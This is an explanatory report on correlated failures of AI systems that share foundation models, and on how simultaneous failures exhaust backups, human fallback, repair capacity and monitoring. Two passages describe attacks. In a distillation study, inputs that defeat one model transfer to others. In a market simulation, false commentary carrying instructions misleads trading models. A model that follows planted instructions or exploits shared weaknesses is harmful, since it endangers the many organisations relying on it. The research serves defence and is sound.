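# Why AI failures that happen together are worse than the same failures spread over time: how backups, human fallback and monitoring run out

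## What does it mean for AI systems to fail together, and what is a backstop?

A correlated failure occurs when several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. AI systems are prone to this because many products run on the same foundation model, a large AI model that one developer trains on broad data and other companies build into many kinds of products. Suppose twenty hospitals each use an AI assistant to check prescriptions. The assistants come from different vendors, but they all run on one foundation model, which fails to detect that two drugs are dangerous together. When a doctor at any of these hospitals prescribes both drugs, the assistant lets the prescription through.

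If this happened at only one hospital, the hospital would probably cope. A pharmacist might catch the error, a neighbouring hospital could take a patient or lend a specialist, and a safety officer comparing incident figures across the region would notice that one site stood out. When all twenty assistants miss the same combination in the same week, each of these protections is weaker, because each depends on the other hospitals working normally. Twenty failures at once may therefore do more harm than the same twenty spread over several years.

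### Common cause, simultaneity and cascade

Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent, whatever the reason. If two assistants each miss one dangerous prescription in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss the same prescription one time in ten thousand. If that happens one time in two hundred instead, their failures are correlated.

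The reason is often a common cause, meaning one fault or event that makes several systems fail. In the hospital example it is the gap in the shared model. Timing is a separate question. A backstop is anything that limits harm once a system has failed, and two failures are simultaneous here if the second arrives before a backstop has recovered from the first. Whether they are simultaneous therefore depends on the backstop. Suppose two poisonings happen three days apart. A pharmacist who stops other work to recheck one ward after the first may be free again in two hours, while a hospital that has used up its stock of an antidote may wait a week for more. The poisonings are then simultaneous for the antidote but not for the pharmacist.

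Failures with a common cause do not always happen at the same time. If doctors rarely prescribe the dangerous pair, the flaw might surface at one hospital in January, at another in March, and at the rest later in the year. These failures are correlated over the year, but each hospital faces its own with rested staff and neighbouring hospitals that are not overloaded, and after the first case or two somebody may warn the others. For the failures to happen together, there must also be a common trigger, an event that turns the hidden fault into actual failures at a given moment.

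AI systems can also fail at the same time without a common cause, or at least without a known one. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same morning. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' separate explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. Anthropic reported an infrastructure issue whose effects had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". If one of those partners was a rival AI provider, part of the episode had a common cause, but the public information did not establish whether one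 was.

Whether the outages shared a cause hardly mattered to anyone who needed a working assistant that morning. Cursor, an AI coding tool that relies on models from several providers, also had trouble and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using several suppliers is an ordinary precaution against losing one of them, but this time two had problems at once. Failures strain a backstop when they happen at the same time, whatever their cause. A common cause matters because it makes simultaneous failures much more frequent than chance alone would.

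In a cascade, by contrast, one system's breakdown overloads or misleads the next. Suppose one hospital's AI assistant goes down and the hospital diverts its patients to another across town. The second hospital's assistant works perfectly, but the wards are now full and the staff are making mistakes. The second hospital had no fault to repair, and a better foundation model would have helped it only by preventing the first hospital's failure.

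The misleading kind of cascade is easy to produce with AI. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, because each rewrite inherited the previous version's errors and added more.

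Two recent frameworks make similar distinctions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is written for organisations that run several AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It distinguishes "monoculture collapse", where agents on similar models share a weakness to the same inputs, from cascading failures, where one agent's errors spread to others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) separates the failure of a single widely used model from the failure of several models together, which can happen when their developers used similar data or designs. A hospital can easily overlook the risk of several models failing together, because buying from a different developer seems like enough protection.

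### Four kinds of backstop

The first kind of backstop is a backup system. A hospital might keep an older rule-based checker running, or pay a second vendor for a spare assistant. Engineers call this redundancy. If only the main system fails, the backup takes over and patients may never know. This works only if the backup does not have the same fault. If many hospitals rent the same backup service, it also works only if the other nineteen hospitals are not switching to it in the same hour.

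Another backstop is human fallback, in which people do the failed system's work by hand or make the decision themselves. Pharmacists, for example, go back to reading charts and looking up drug interactions. Human fallback depends less on other sites than any other backstop does, because a pharmacist can read a chart even when other hospitals' systems have failed too. But if checking by hand takes more hours than the pharmacists on shift have, the hospital needs extra pharmacists from an agency or a neighbouring hospital, and it will find them only if other hospitals aren't looking for them at the same time.

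Emergency capacity means the shared repair teams, emergency services and spare resources that a failed site can call on, such as the vendor's engineers, a poisons advice line, ambulances, or intensive-care beds in the next town. Sharing them is sensible, since a hospital that kept all of this for itself would pay for people and beds that stood idle nearly all the time. But sharing assumes that only a few sites will call at once. A site's own reserve is the stock, time or spare staff that keeps it going for a while after a failure. It is meant to last until help comes, so it indirectly relies on the same assumption.

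Monitoring is special among the four because the other three often depend on it. An outage is obvious, but the fault in the hospital example produces no error message or blank screen, so nobody switches to the backup or calls the engineers until a person notices something wrong or an alarm goes off. Much monitoring works by comparison, so a hospital is investigated if it has more poisonings than its peers. If all its peers have the same fault, the hospital looks normal. Having a second AI model review the first one's answers avoids that problem, but it works only if the two models do not share a blind spot.

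Safety engineers call the layering of such protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which applies the idea to techniques for keeping AI systems safe, compares a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten weaker ones that each fail with probability 0.1. If disaster requires all ten to fail, and they fail independently, its probability is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If whatever defeats one technique defeats them all, the probability of disaster is 0.1, and the ten layers protect less well than the single stronger technique. Real backstops fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends heavily on how much the systems have in common.

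### Why AI systems share faults

One reason AI systems have a lot in common is that the most advanced models are expensive to build. Hammond and colleagues argue that only well-resourced organisations can afford to create them, so there are few, and that if current trends continue, many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. They also note that newer developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, have built competitive models more cheaply. If that continues, more models will be available, though hospitals and banks could still choose the same two or three.

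The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. It reports that a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of users. A fault in one model can therefore spread to all the applications that depend on it, across several sectors at once. The review adds that developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to find out which applications a given model supports.

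This is good evidence that the dependence exists, but it doesn't include market shares, so we can't use it to work out how large the dependence is or how many hospitals in one region would lose their assistants together. Harder numbers exist for particular products. In 2021, about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor, HireVue, for hiring tools. That figure is for a product rather than a foundation model, but it shows how far large, competing organisations will converge on one supplier.

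Different models can also share faults. Their developers train them on much the same material, especially large portions of the public internet, so an error or gap that is common online can end up in all of them. Hammond and colleagues also point to models that learn from text produced by other models. A mistake can then pass from one company's model to another's, even if the companies have no contract or shared code. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as convergence, meaning that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

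*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, in sets of up to 349 models. They agreed substantially, and more so when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a hospital that buys the two best products on the market to protect itself may get less protection than it expects.

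*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three rival models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as possible explanations. The correlations probably overstate how much the models share a fault, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even when they work independently. The other study is better evidence for the hospital case because it looked at agreement on wrong answers to questions whose answers were knowable at the time.

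### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers all relying on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. Computer security researchers had already borrowed it for much the same reason.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own judgement or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list, when an independent ranking might have found a better candidate. They proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is always some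 algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm would rationally adopt whatever its rival did. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that merely share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They also proposed measuring the effect as the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two screening tools each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independence predicts that 1% will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 3%, the ratio is three.

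In their experiments, shared training data reliably raised this ratio. Shared foundation models gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how a developer adapted the model. Training a small new layer on top of an unchanged model led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. Two products built on one foundation model may therefore share fewer faults than their common origin suggests, so someone has to check how much their failures overlap.

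Later work has disputed how much harm monoculture does in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss to overall welfare is modest if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt a common technology, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Both replies seem reasonable, but they concern the quality of decisions in a working market and do not address the farmer's worry about a shock that strikes every field in the same season.

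### The claim as a chain

That worry, applied to AI, has four steps:

1. Many AI systems share a fault.
2. The fault makes them fail at the same time.
3. Because they fail at the same time, the backstops fail or run out.
4. Without backstops, nobody can contain the harm.

The evidence for the first step is already fairly strong, at least for the existence of shared faults, if not their extent. None of the later steps follows automatically from the one before. The flaw that surfaced hospital by hospital over a year meets the first step but not the second. A region with plenty of pharmacists could reach the second step without reaching the third. Hospitals could also lose every backstop for an afternoon and see some serious injuries, but the harm would be contained if they were back to normal by evening.

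Arguments about catastrophe depend most on the fourth step, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's account of a "correlated automation failure". This step requires what Hacker and colleagues call collective harm, in which the damage exceeds the sum of the individual injuries because an institution has stopped working. Researchers are also least equipped to test this step. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no established methods for modelling what happens when a single point of failure in AI fails, and noted that it is hard to predict how failures spread through a society's connected systems.

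## What makes a shared fault strike everywhere at the same moment?

If the AI assistants at twenty hospitals share a flaw, it may still cause failures at different hospitals months apart. The failures coincide only if a trigger reaches many hospitals within the time a backstop needs to recover.

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades because a power plant relies on several copies of each safety system and is in danger if they all fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency's handbook on instruments and controls, *Protecting Against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), makes the same distinction between a hidden fault and the event that triggers it. It counts failures as concurrent if there is no time for repair or recovery between them, and this report uses the same test for simultaneous failures.

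The handbook treats avoiding common triggers as no less important than avoiding faults. Nobody can prove that a large piece of software has no faults, but designers can sometimes make sure nothing sets them off. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, also notes that a defect does no harm if the conditions that trigger it never arise.

Triggers matter more in software than in older analogue equipment. Engineers assumed that any common fault in analogue equipment would come from a slow process such as corrosion, which rarely ruins every copy in the same hour. But identical programs that receive the same input all respond the same way at once.

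### Cause and coupling

Engineers also distinguish why a component fails from why others fail with it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the first the failure cause and the second the coupling factor. In the hospital example, the failure cause is the model's missing information about the dangerous pair. The coupling factor is the shared foundation model, which gave all twenty assistants the same gap. Other coupling factors include shared maintenance, procedures, location and environment.

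The coupling factor determines how many systems one cause can reach. Bao and colleagues examined a reactor shutdown system with sixteen identical processors in four divisions, each with two racks of two processors. The processors differ only in location. A flaw in their common software could disable all sixteen, while a problem confined to one location might disable the four in a division or the two in a rack.

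AI products can have several coupling factors at once. Two hospitals might use the same model, rent computing from the same cloud company and take updates on the same night. They make the same mistakes because they share a model, but the cloud company and update schedule affect when they fail. Using different cloud companies and update nights could therefore spread the failures out, even if both hospitals kept the same model.

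### One cause, staggered failures

A single cause doesn't have to make everything fail at one moment. Risk analyses of nuclear plants usually assume that it does, and put all the failures at the start of an accident as a worst case. Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, built a more realistic model for the French electricity company EDF. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

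In their model, shocks arrive at random. After a "lethal" shock, every component fails before the end of the period under study. After a "non-lethal" one, each component has a fixed probability of failing. In both cases the computer draws a separate failure time for each component, so the failures are staggered even though one event caused them all.

Picoco and Rychkov ran the model ten million times for four emergency diesel generators over 24 hours. Their inputs imply that each generator fails independently about once in 880 hours. A non-lethal shock occurs about once in 11,500 hours and gives each generator a 49% chance of failing, and a lethal shock occurs about once in 490,000 hours. At these rates, shocks alone would disable all four generators in about one 24-hour run in 6,000, compared with about one in two million for four independent failures.

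Whether the plant then loses all its power depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a shock comes in hour 4, and the generators stop in hours 6, 11, 15 and 22. If a crew needs three hours to restart a generator, only one is down at a time, but if it needs a full day, all four are down by hour 22.

The published model doesn't include repair, which Picoco and Rychkov list as an open question. They also want to test the staggering over longer periods, for which operating data are scarce. They used the ten million runs to check that the program reproduced the rates they had put in, so the runs are not evidence of how far apart real generators fail.

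Still, the model describes many AI failures better than the assumption that everything breaks at once. A new treatment guideline that recommends the dangerous pair would act as a shock, but doctors at the twenty hospitals would adopt it over several weeks. The poisonings would happen at different times, so some backstops would recover between them. Other triggers cause failures much closer together.

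### An update that reaches everyone at once

Many AI products run on the developer's computers, and a hospital's software sends text there and gets an answer back. When the developer replaces the model, every customer may get the new one with their next request, without installing anything. If the new version confuses milligrams with micrograms, the update both introduces the fault and triggers it, and all twenty hospitals start getting wrong doses the same morning.

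An update can also trigger an older fault. A hospital's software might work only if the model's answers come in a particular format, a dependence nobody noticed because the format never changed. If a new model changes the format, the software may misread its answers, even if they are better. Programs on customers' own machines can fail together in the same way if they update automatically, as happened with the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024.

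The IAEA lists human actions among the most important triggers across industries. One of its remedies is a rule against changing settings in several backup channels at the same time. A vendor could apply the same rule by updating one hospital first and waiting before updating the rest. The new version would still contain the fault, but the other nineteen hospitals would be working normally when it appeared.

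### An outage at a shared provider

An outage can happen even when the model has no flaw. If a routing error stops requests from reaching the developer's computers, every product that depends on them stops answering within seconds. The failure can also start at a company that the product's owner has no contract with. For example, a hospital may buy an assistant from a small vendor that rents a model from a developer, which rents its computers from a cloud company. If the cloud company fails, the hospital loses its assistant.

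An outage makes failures happen all at once, but people notice it quickly, and one repair can restore service for everyone. It is therefore most dangerous for work that can't wait an hour. A faulty update that makes answers subtly worse may do more harm, because nobody starts to repair it until someone notices the errors.

### A common input, such as market news

Systems can also fail together because they all receive the same information. The simplest example is a date. Software that mishandles 29 February will do so everywhere on that day, and the IAEA lists such dates among its triggers. News can have a similar effect on AI systems that trade shares. If many of them read a misleading story and share a tendency to treat it as accurate, they all sell. The price then falls, and they all receive the fall as new information.

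In September 2026, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this in simulated markets. They started from a simple piece of mathematics. Part of each trader's behaviour pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and the rest does something else. If that remainder has variance σ² for each of N traders, and an average correlation ρ between traders, the variance of its average is

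(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their separate quirks cancel out. The second does not shrink, however many there are.

Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied in mispricing, recent price movement, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that mispricing explained, and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models could not bring this below 0.010, however many were included, whereas averaging eight independent models would have reduced it to about 0.003.

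Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, on both general tests of capability. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two highly capable models from different companies make mistakes together more than two weaker models from the same company.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a set of seven contains only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out an effect of the developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a much larger study, did find that models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers. The remainder is also not purely error, because it includes correlation that arises when two good models both respond sensibly to analysts' views.

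The researchers then built a market for a single asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were all copies of one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A market maker quoted prices, which moved with the balance of orders. The main measure was tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

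When the information was accurate, tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced the random traders, in five runs of each set-up. In a market made up entirely of language models, it was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The price reached the true value faster because the traders agreed with one another and were right.

In the last experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every language-model trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version the comments were ordinary and mixed, and the models still beat the random traders. In the other, the traders read in all eight comments that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should use a lower figure. Tracking error then rose steeply with the share of language models. When they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

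When the true value jumped to 120, for example, the models should have bought. The commentary persuaded many of them that the asset was worth less than its price, so they sold. With ordinary commentary, every order had moved the price towards the true value. With this commentary, the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, so Sonnet did worse than chance. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but three models are too few to show a pattern.

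This is good evidence that a trigger matters separately from a shared tendency, because the models and the market were the same in both versions and only the common input changed. It also shows one way a backstop can disappear. In an ordinary market, traders who know better buy what others have wrongly sold, but here everyone had read the same commentary, so nobody was left to do that.

The size of the effect is much weaker evidence about real markets. The figure of five to seven comes from three runs per set-up, in a market with no human investors and constant false commentary. The commentary also included instructions to the models, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not test whether rival companies' models would be misled by the same false commentary at the same time. Ross and colleagues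 acknowledge that the effect could be larger or smaller in real markets, which have many connected assets and traders who adapt.

### An attack that works on every copy

An accidental trigger has to reach many systems by chance or through a common channel, but an attacker can choose when to set off the fault. Someone who finds an input that makes one copy of a model misbehave can expect it to work on other copies, because they respond alike. The attacker can then use it against many organisations in the same hour, perhaps on a holiday when few people are on duty.

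Using different models may not prevent simultaneous failures, because the models can inherit the same weakness. Developers often train one model on the answers of a more capable one, a process called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues asked whether distillation passes on weaknesses as well as skills. They counted how many different inputs they needed to get at least one harmful answer from every model in a group of language models. A low count means that the models share weaknesses.

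| Average number of inputs needed to defeat every model | Group of six | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus's answers | 1.73 | 3.82 |

In a separate group of ten small models, the number needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. A company that tested each model separately would have missed most of the change.

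Part of the fall may reflect weaker individual models, since the extra training made them somewhat easier to defeat. The main experiments also used the models' internal probabilities, which an outsider attacking a commercial service usually lacks. After distillation, defeating all eight models from the five developers still took nearly four inputs on average, so one input was usually not enough. Having to find several inputs slows an attacker, but it offers much less protection once the attacker has them, because sending four inputs takes hardly longer than sending one.

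### A common reaction

Systems can become unavailable together even if only one has failed. Suppose twenty hospitals use the same AI assistant to check prescriptions. On Monday, one of them traces a poisoning to the assistant, and the vendor confirms the flaw. A regulator warns the other nineteen, and by Tuesday noon all twenty have switched their assistants off and their pharmacists are checking prescriptions by hand. The flaw might otherwise have surfaced at one hospital after another over a year, but the warning led all of them to lose their assistants at once.

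Switching the assistants off may still be the right decision if the flaw is deadly and the pharmacists can cope without them. The hospitals could also keep the assistants running and install a fix, but if they all install it the same night, any fault in it will affect them all at once.

Automatic safeguards can produce the same result without anyone deciding anything. The IAEA warns that self-tests meant to protect a system sometimes take it offline when it is working properly. If every hospital has the same self-test, one odd but harmless input could switch off all the assistants. Reasoning and experience with nuclear plants make this trigger plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in AI systems.

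### What spreads failures out

The main objection is that AI systems with the same foundation model are rarely identical in use. One hospital's assistant has instructions written for a children's ward, another's reads records in a different format, and a third still runs last year's version. The IAEA points out that whether a hidden software fault causes a failure may depend on the whole history of inputs and on the system's internal state. Systems with the same fault but different histories may therefore not fail together.

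Bommasani and colleagues found that how a developer adapts a foundation model affects how many failures the resulting products share. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared groups of twenty small image classifiers. Groups whose members had different designs and training were much harder to defeat with a few inputs than groups whose members differed only in their random starting point. In the market simulation, part of the correlation arose because all the traders began with the same cash and shares and ran into their limits at similar times, whereas real investors start from different positions.

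Little is known about how much protection these differences give. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015), in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, reported that even the nuclear industry had no comprehensive measure of diversity and no agreement on how much is enough. The AI studies measure how often models err alike or how many inputs defeat them. They don't measure how many days would separate the failures of two hospitals with different prompts or versions, and a backstop needs that time to recover.

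The benefit also depends on the trigger. Different prompts may stop one misleading story from fooling every assistant, but they do nothing during an outage at the provider. Different update schedules separate failures in time if someone notices the fault soon enough. A vendor that updates two hospitals a day takes ten days to reach all twenty. If the first hospital notices the problem by the second day, the vendor can stop the rollout before it reaches at least sixteen of them. If the problem takes a month to appear, all twenty will already have the faulty version.

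## Why do twenty failures at once do more harm than twenty in a row?

Suppose the twenty hospitals share four repair teams, and a hospital whose assistant fails has to do without it until a team has spent one day on site. If one assistant fails each week, a team is always free and each outage lasts one day. Over twenty weeks the outages add up to 20 site-days, where a site-day is one hospital without its assistant for one day.

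If all twenty fail on the same morning, the teams can repair only four hospitals a day. The first four are down for one day, the next four for two days, and the last four for five. In total the region loses

4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 60 site-days

That is three times as much, although there were still twenty failures and each repair still took one day. Hospitals spent the extra 40 site-days waiting for a team.

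A planner could easily overlook this shortage because the four teams can make 28 repairs a week between them, which is more than they need even in the week when every hospital has a failure. If the same twenty failures had come at four a day from Monday to Friday, no hospital would have waited, and the total would again have been 20 site-days.

The same reasoning works for any number of failures N and any number of teams c. If c divides N, the work takes N/c days, and c hospitals come back at the end of each day. The total is therefore c × (1 + 2 + ... + N/c). The whole numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, which gives

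N(N/c + 1)/2 site-days

This equals N²/(2c) + N/2, so for large N the harm grows roughly with the square of the number of failures. With four teams, forty simultaneous failures result in 220 site-days of harm, nearly four times as much as twenty. Forty staggered failures do only twice as much harm as twenty. If the region also doubled its teams to eight, the forty simultaneous failures would result in 120 site-days, and the average hospital would wait no longer than it did with twenty failures and four teams. The danger grows when more hospitals depend on one model and the number of people who can repair it stays the same.

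### A reserve that runs out

Most hospitals can get through a short outage. Suppose each can last two days before serious harm begins, perhaps because its pharmacists can work enough overtime to check every prescription by hand for that long.

With one failure a week, no failure lasts into a third day, so there is no serious harm. When all twenty hospitals fail together, the first eight are restored in time, but four spend one day without a reserve, four spend two days and four spend three, for a total of 24 site-days of serious harm. Eight simultaneous failures would have caused none, and forty would have caused 144.

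*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) describes the same pattern in general terms. Impacts below a system's threshold of recovery do not accumulate, while larger ones can do irreversible damage. At the hospitals, however, even small failures would accumulate unless the pharmacists had time to rest between them. If one hospital's assistant failed every other day, the hospital's reserve would run down even though each outage was short.

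Now suppose the fault also disables three of the four repair teams, because they diagnose problems with software built on the same foundation model. The remaining team visits one hospital a day, so the last hospital waits until day 20. The outages total 210 site-days. At eighteen hospitals, the outage outlasts the reserves by one to eighteen days, so the serious harm is 1 + 2 + ... + 18 = 171 site-days.

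| | Outage (site-days) | Serious harm (site-days) |
|---|---|---|
| One failure a week, four teams | 20 | 0 |
| One failure a week, one team | 20 | 0 |
| Twenty failures at once, four teams | 60 | 24 |
| Twenty failures at once, one team | 210 | 171 |

Every row has the same number of failures, and each failure needs the same repair. The differences come entirely from the wait for repair teams and the threshold at which a reserve runs out. Losing three teams makes no difference when failures come one at a time, so a region could have isolated failures for years without anyone learning that its repair teams depend on the model they repair.

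The example leaves out some things that would make the simultaneous case worse, such as mistakes by exhausted staff, and some that would make it less harmful, such as sending the teams first to the hospitals with the smallest reserves.

### Why bunching raises expected harm

In the example, the first four failures on a given morning add one site-day each. The next four add two each, because those hospitals wait behind the first four, and the last four add five each. Harm is convex in the number of sites down if each additional failure adds at least as much harm as the one before. When that is true, varying the number of failures around a fixed average never lowers expected harm, by Jensen's inequality. If h(n) is the harm when n sites fail together, the average of h(n) is at least as large as h of the average n.

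Suppose that exactly eight hospitals in one region fail together every month. With four teams, that causes 4 × (1 + 2) = 12 site-days of downtime a month. In another region with four teams, either no hospitals fail or sixteen do, with equal probability each month. The average is still eight failures, but sixteen failures cause 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 40 site-days of downtime, so the monthly average is 20. No outage in the first region lasts longer than the hospitals' two-day reserve, but a month with sixteen failures in the second causes 12 site-days of serious harm, or an average of six a month.

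Planners can test for convexity without knowing the whole curve. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) compares two equal doses of something with an uneven pair, such as 140% of the dose followed by 60%. If the uneven pair does more harm, harm is convex over that range. For the repair teams, two mornings with eight failures each cost 24 site-days in total, while a morning with twelve and a morning with four cost 28. The test requires a precise measure of harm, which site-days provide, but deaths or injuries may not rise in proportion to site-days, so a full analysis would have to measure those too.

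There is also a general reason to expect harm to be convex, at least at first, so that a large stone hurts more than the same weight of pebbles. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, point out that anything that has lasted a long time must be nearly immune to small shocks, because it has survived so many. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If each did its proportional share of the damage a large earthquake does to a coffee cup, no cup would last.

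Hospitals deal with small software problems all the time, so one more isolated failure probably does little lasting damage. We can't tell from the argument how many simultaneous failures a region can take before harm rises steeply, and the argument applies only until something breaks.

### What power cuts show about queues

Electricity companies record when each line fails and when a crew restores it, which is the kind of data the example needs. In *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data*, Carrington, Dobson and Wang (2020) grouped 32,291 outages at one American company into 2,618 events, each lasting from the first failure until every line was working again.

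They derived a formula for the customer-hours lost in an event with n outages, and one of its terms grows with n². Divided by the number of customers affected, it gives an average wait of

d + (n − 1)(r − o)/2

Here d is the delay before the first repair, r is the average time between repairs, and o is the average time between outages. If every line fails at once, o is zero, and with one repair team that takes a day per job, the formula gives (n + 1)/2 days, as in the hospital example. If the crews restore lines as fast as new ones fail, r equals o, and nobody waits longer in a large event than in a small one.

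The company came close to that. Crews restored a line about every 59 minutes in an event with 10 outages, and about every 31 minutes in one with 100. Putting the fitted averages into the formula gives an average wait of about 152 minutes in the smaller event and 180 in the larger, so ten times as many outages made the average wait only about a fifth longer.

The main reason is that the outages were not simultaneous. In the larger events a new line failed about every 30 minutes, and crews were already at work during the storm. If all 100 lines had failed at the start and crews had kept the same pace, the formula would give an average wait of about 27 hours. That is probably too long. Crews cannot restore a line before it fails, so the 31-minute pace may partly reflect how quickly the outages arrived, and crews with 100 broken lines might have worked faster. Still, the gap between three hours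 and 27 shows how much the wait depends on whether failures happen at once or only within the same week. Carrington and colleagues limited their results to events with at most 250 outages, because larger ones were too rare.

In *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system*, Wang, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) examined 168,462 outages from twenty years in Indianapolis. The time needed to restore everything rose with the number of outages, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the southern half of the city, their fitted curve for wind gives roughly 7 hours for 10 outages and 36 hours for 100. In one of the six rainfall zones, the curve steepened after about 100 outages, and they suggest that repair resources may run short at that point.

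These curves are weaker evidence for a queue than they seem. A bad storm causes more outages and also blocks roads, so each repair may take longer even if there are enough crews. An event ends only when the last line is back, so a longer event leaves more time for further outages to be added to it. The slowest of 100 repairs will also usually take longer than the slowest of 10, with or without a queue. The levelling off suggests that companies find ways to speed up when a great deal is broken. The hospital example has a fixed number of teams, so its growth with the square of N best describes what happens when nobody can send more help.

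### Risk that a larger group does not average out

Bunching can matter even where there is no queue. If harm is exactly proportional to the number of failures, bunching them leaves the average harm unchanged but makes the worst periods much worse. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work this out for groups of AI agents that share a foundation model. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

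In their model, part of each agent's harm is independent of the other agents, and part comes from a common shock that hits every agent at once. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases.

In one illustration, they set the agents' own harm at 0.15 on average and gave the common shock a 3% chance of adding 1 to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. As the group grows, the agents' own parts average out, like the traders' separate quirks in Ross and colleagues' formula. But of the worst 5 periods in 100, 3 will contain the shock, with harm of 1.15 per agent, and 2 will not, with harm of 0.15, so the average across the five is 0.75. This average would be the same for a million agents as for a few thousand.

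Nagaraj and Lee call this a floor. For a shock of size M with probability p, own harm averaging μ, and a tail made up of the worst fraction q of cases, the floor is

μ + Mp/q

as long as p is no larger than q. If the same shocks had struck agents independently, a very large group would have had harm of about 0.18 even in its worst periods. Expected harm is identical in the two cases, so an analyst who looked only at averages would see no difference between them.

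The floor affects how large a buffer a group needs. In another illustration, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 to cover harm at the 99% level, while each of 256 independent agents needs only $153. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782, about five times as much as if they were independent. A hospital group whose systems share a model would likewise reserve too little if it assumed they fail independently.

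All these numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose them to show the structure of the problem, and they say the main open question is how to calibrate them to real deployments. A floor follows almost immediately from assuming a shock that hits everyone. Its height depends on how often such a shock comes and how many agents it reaches, neither of which can be derived from the model.

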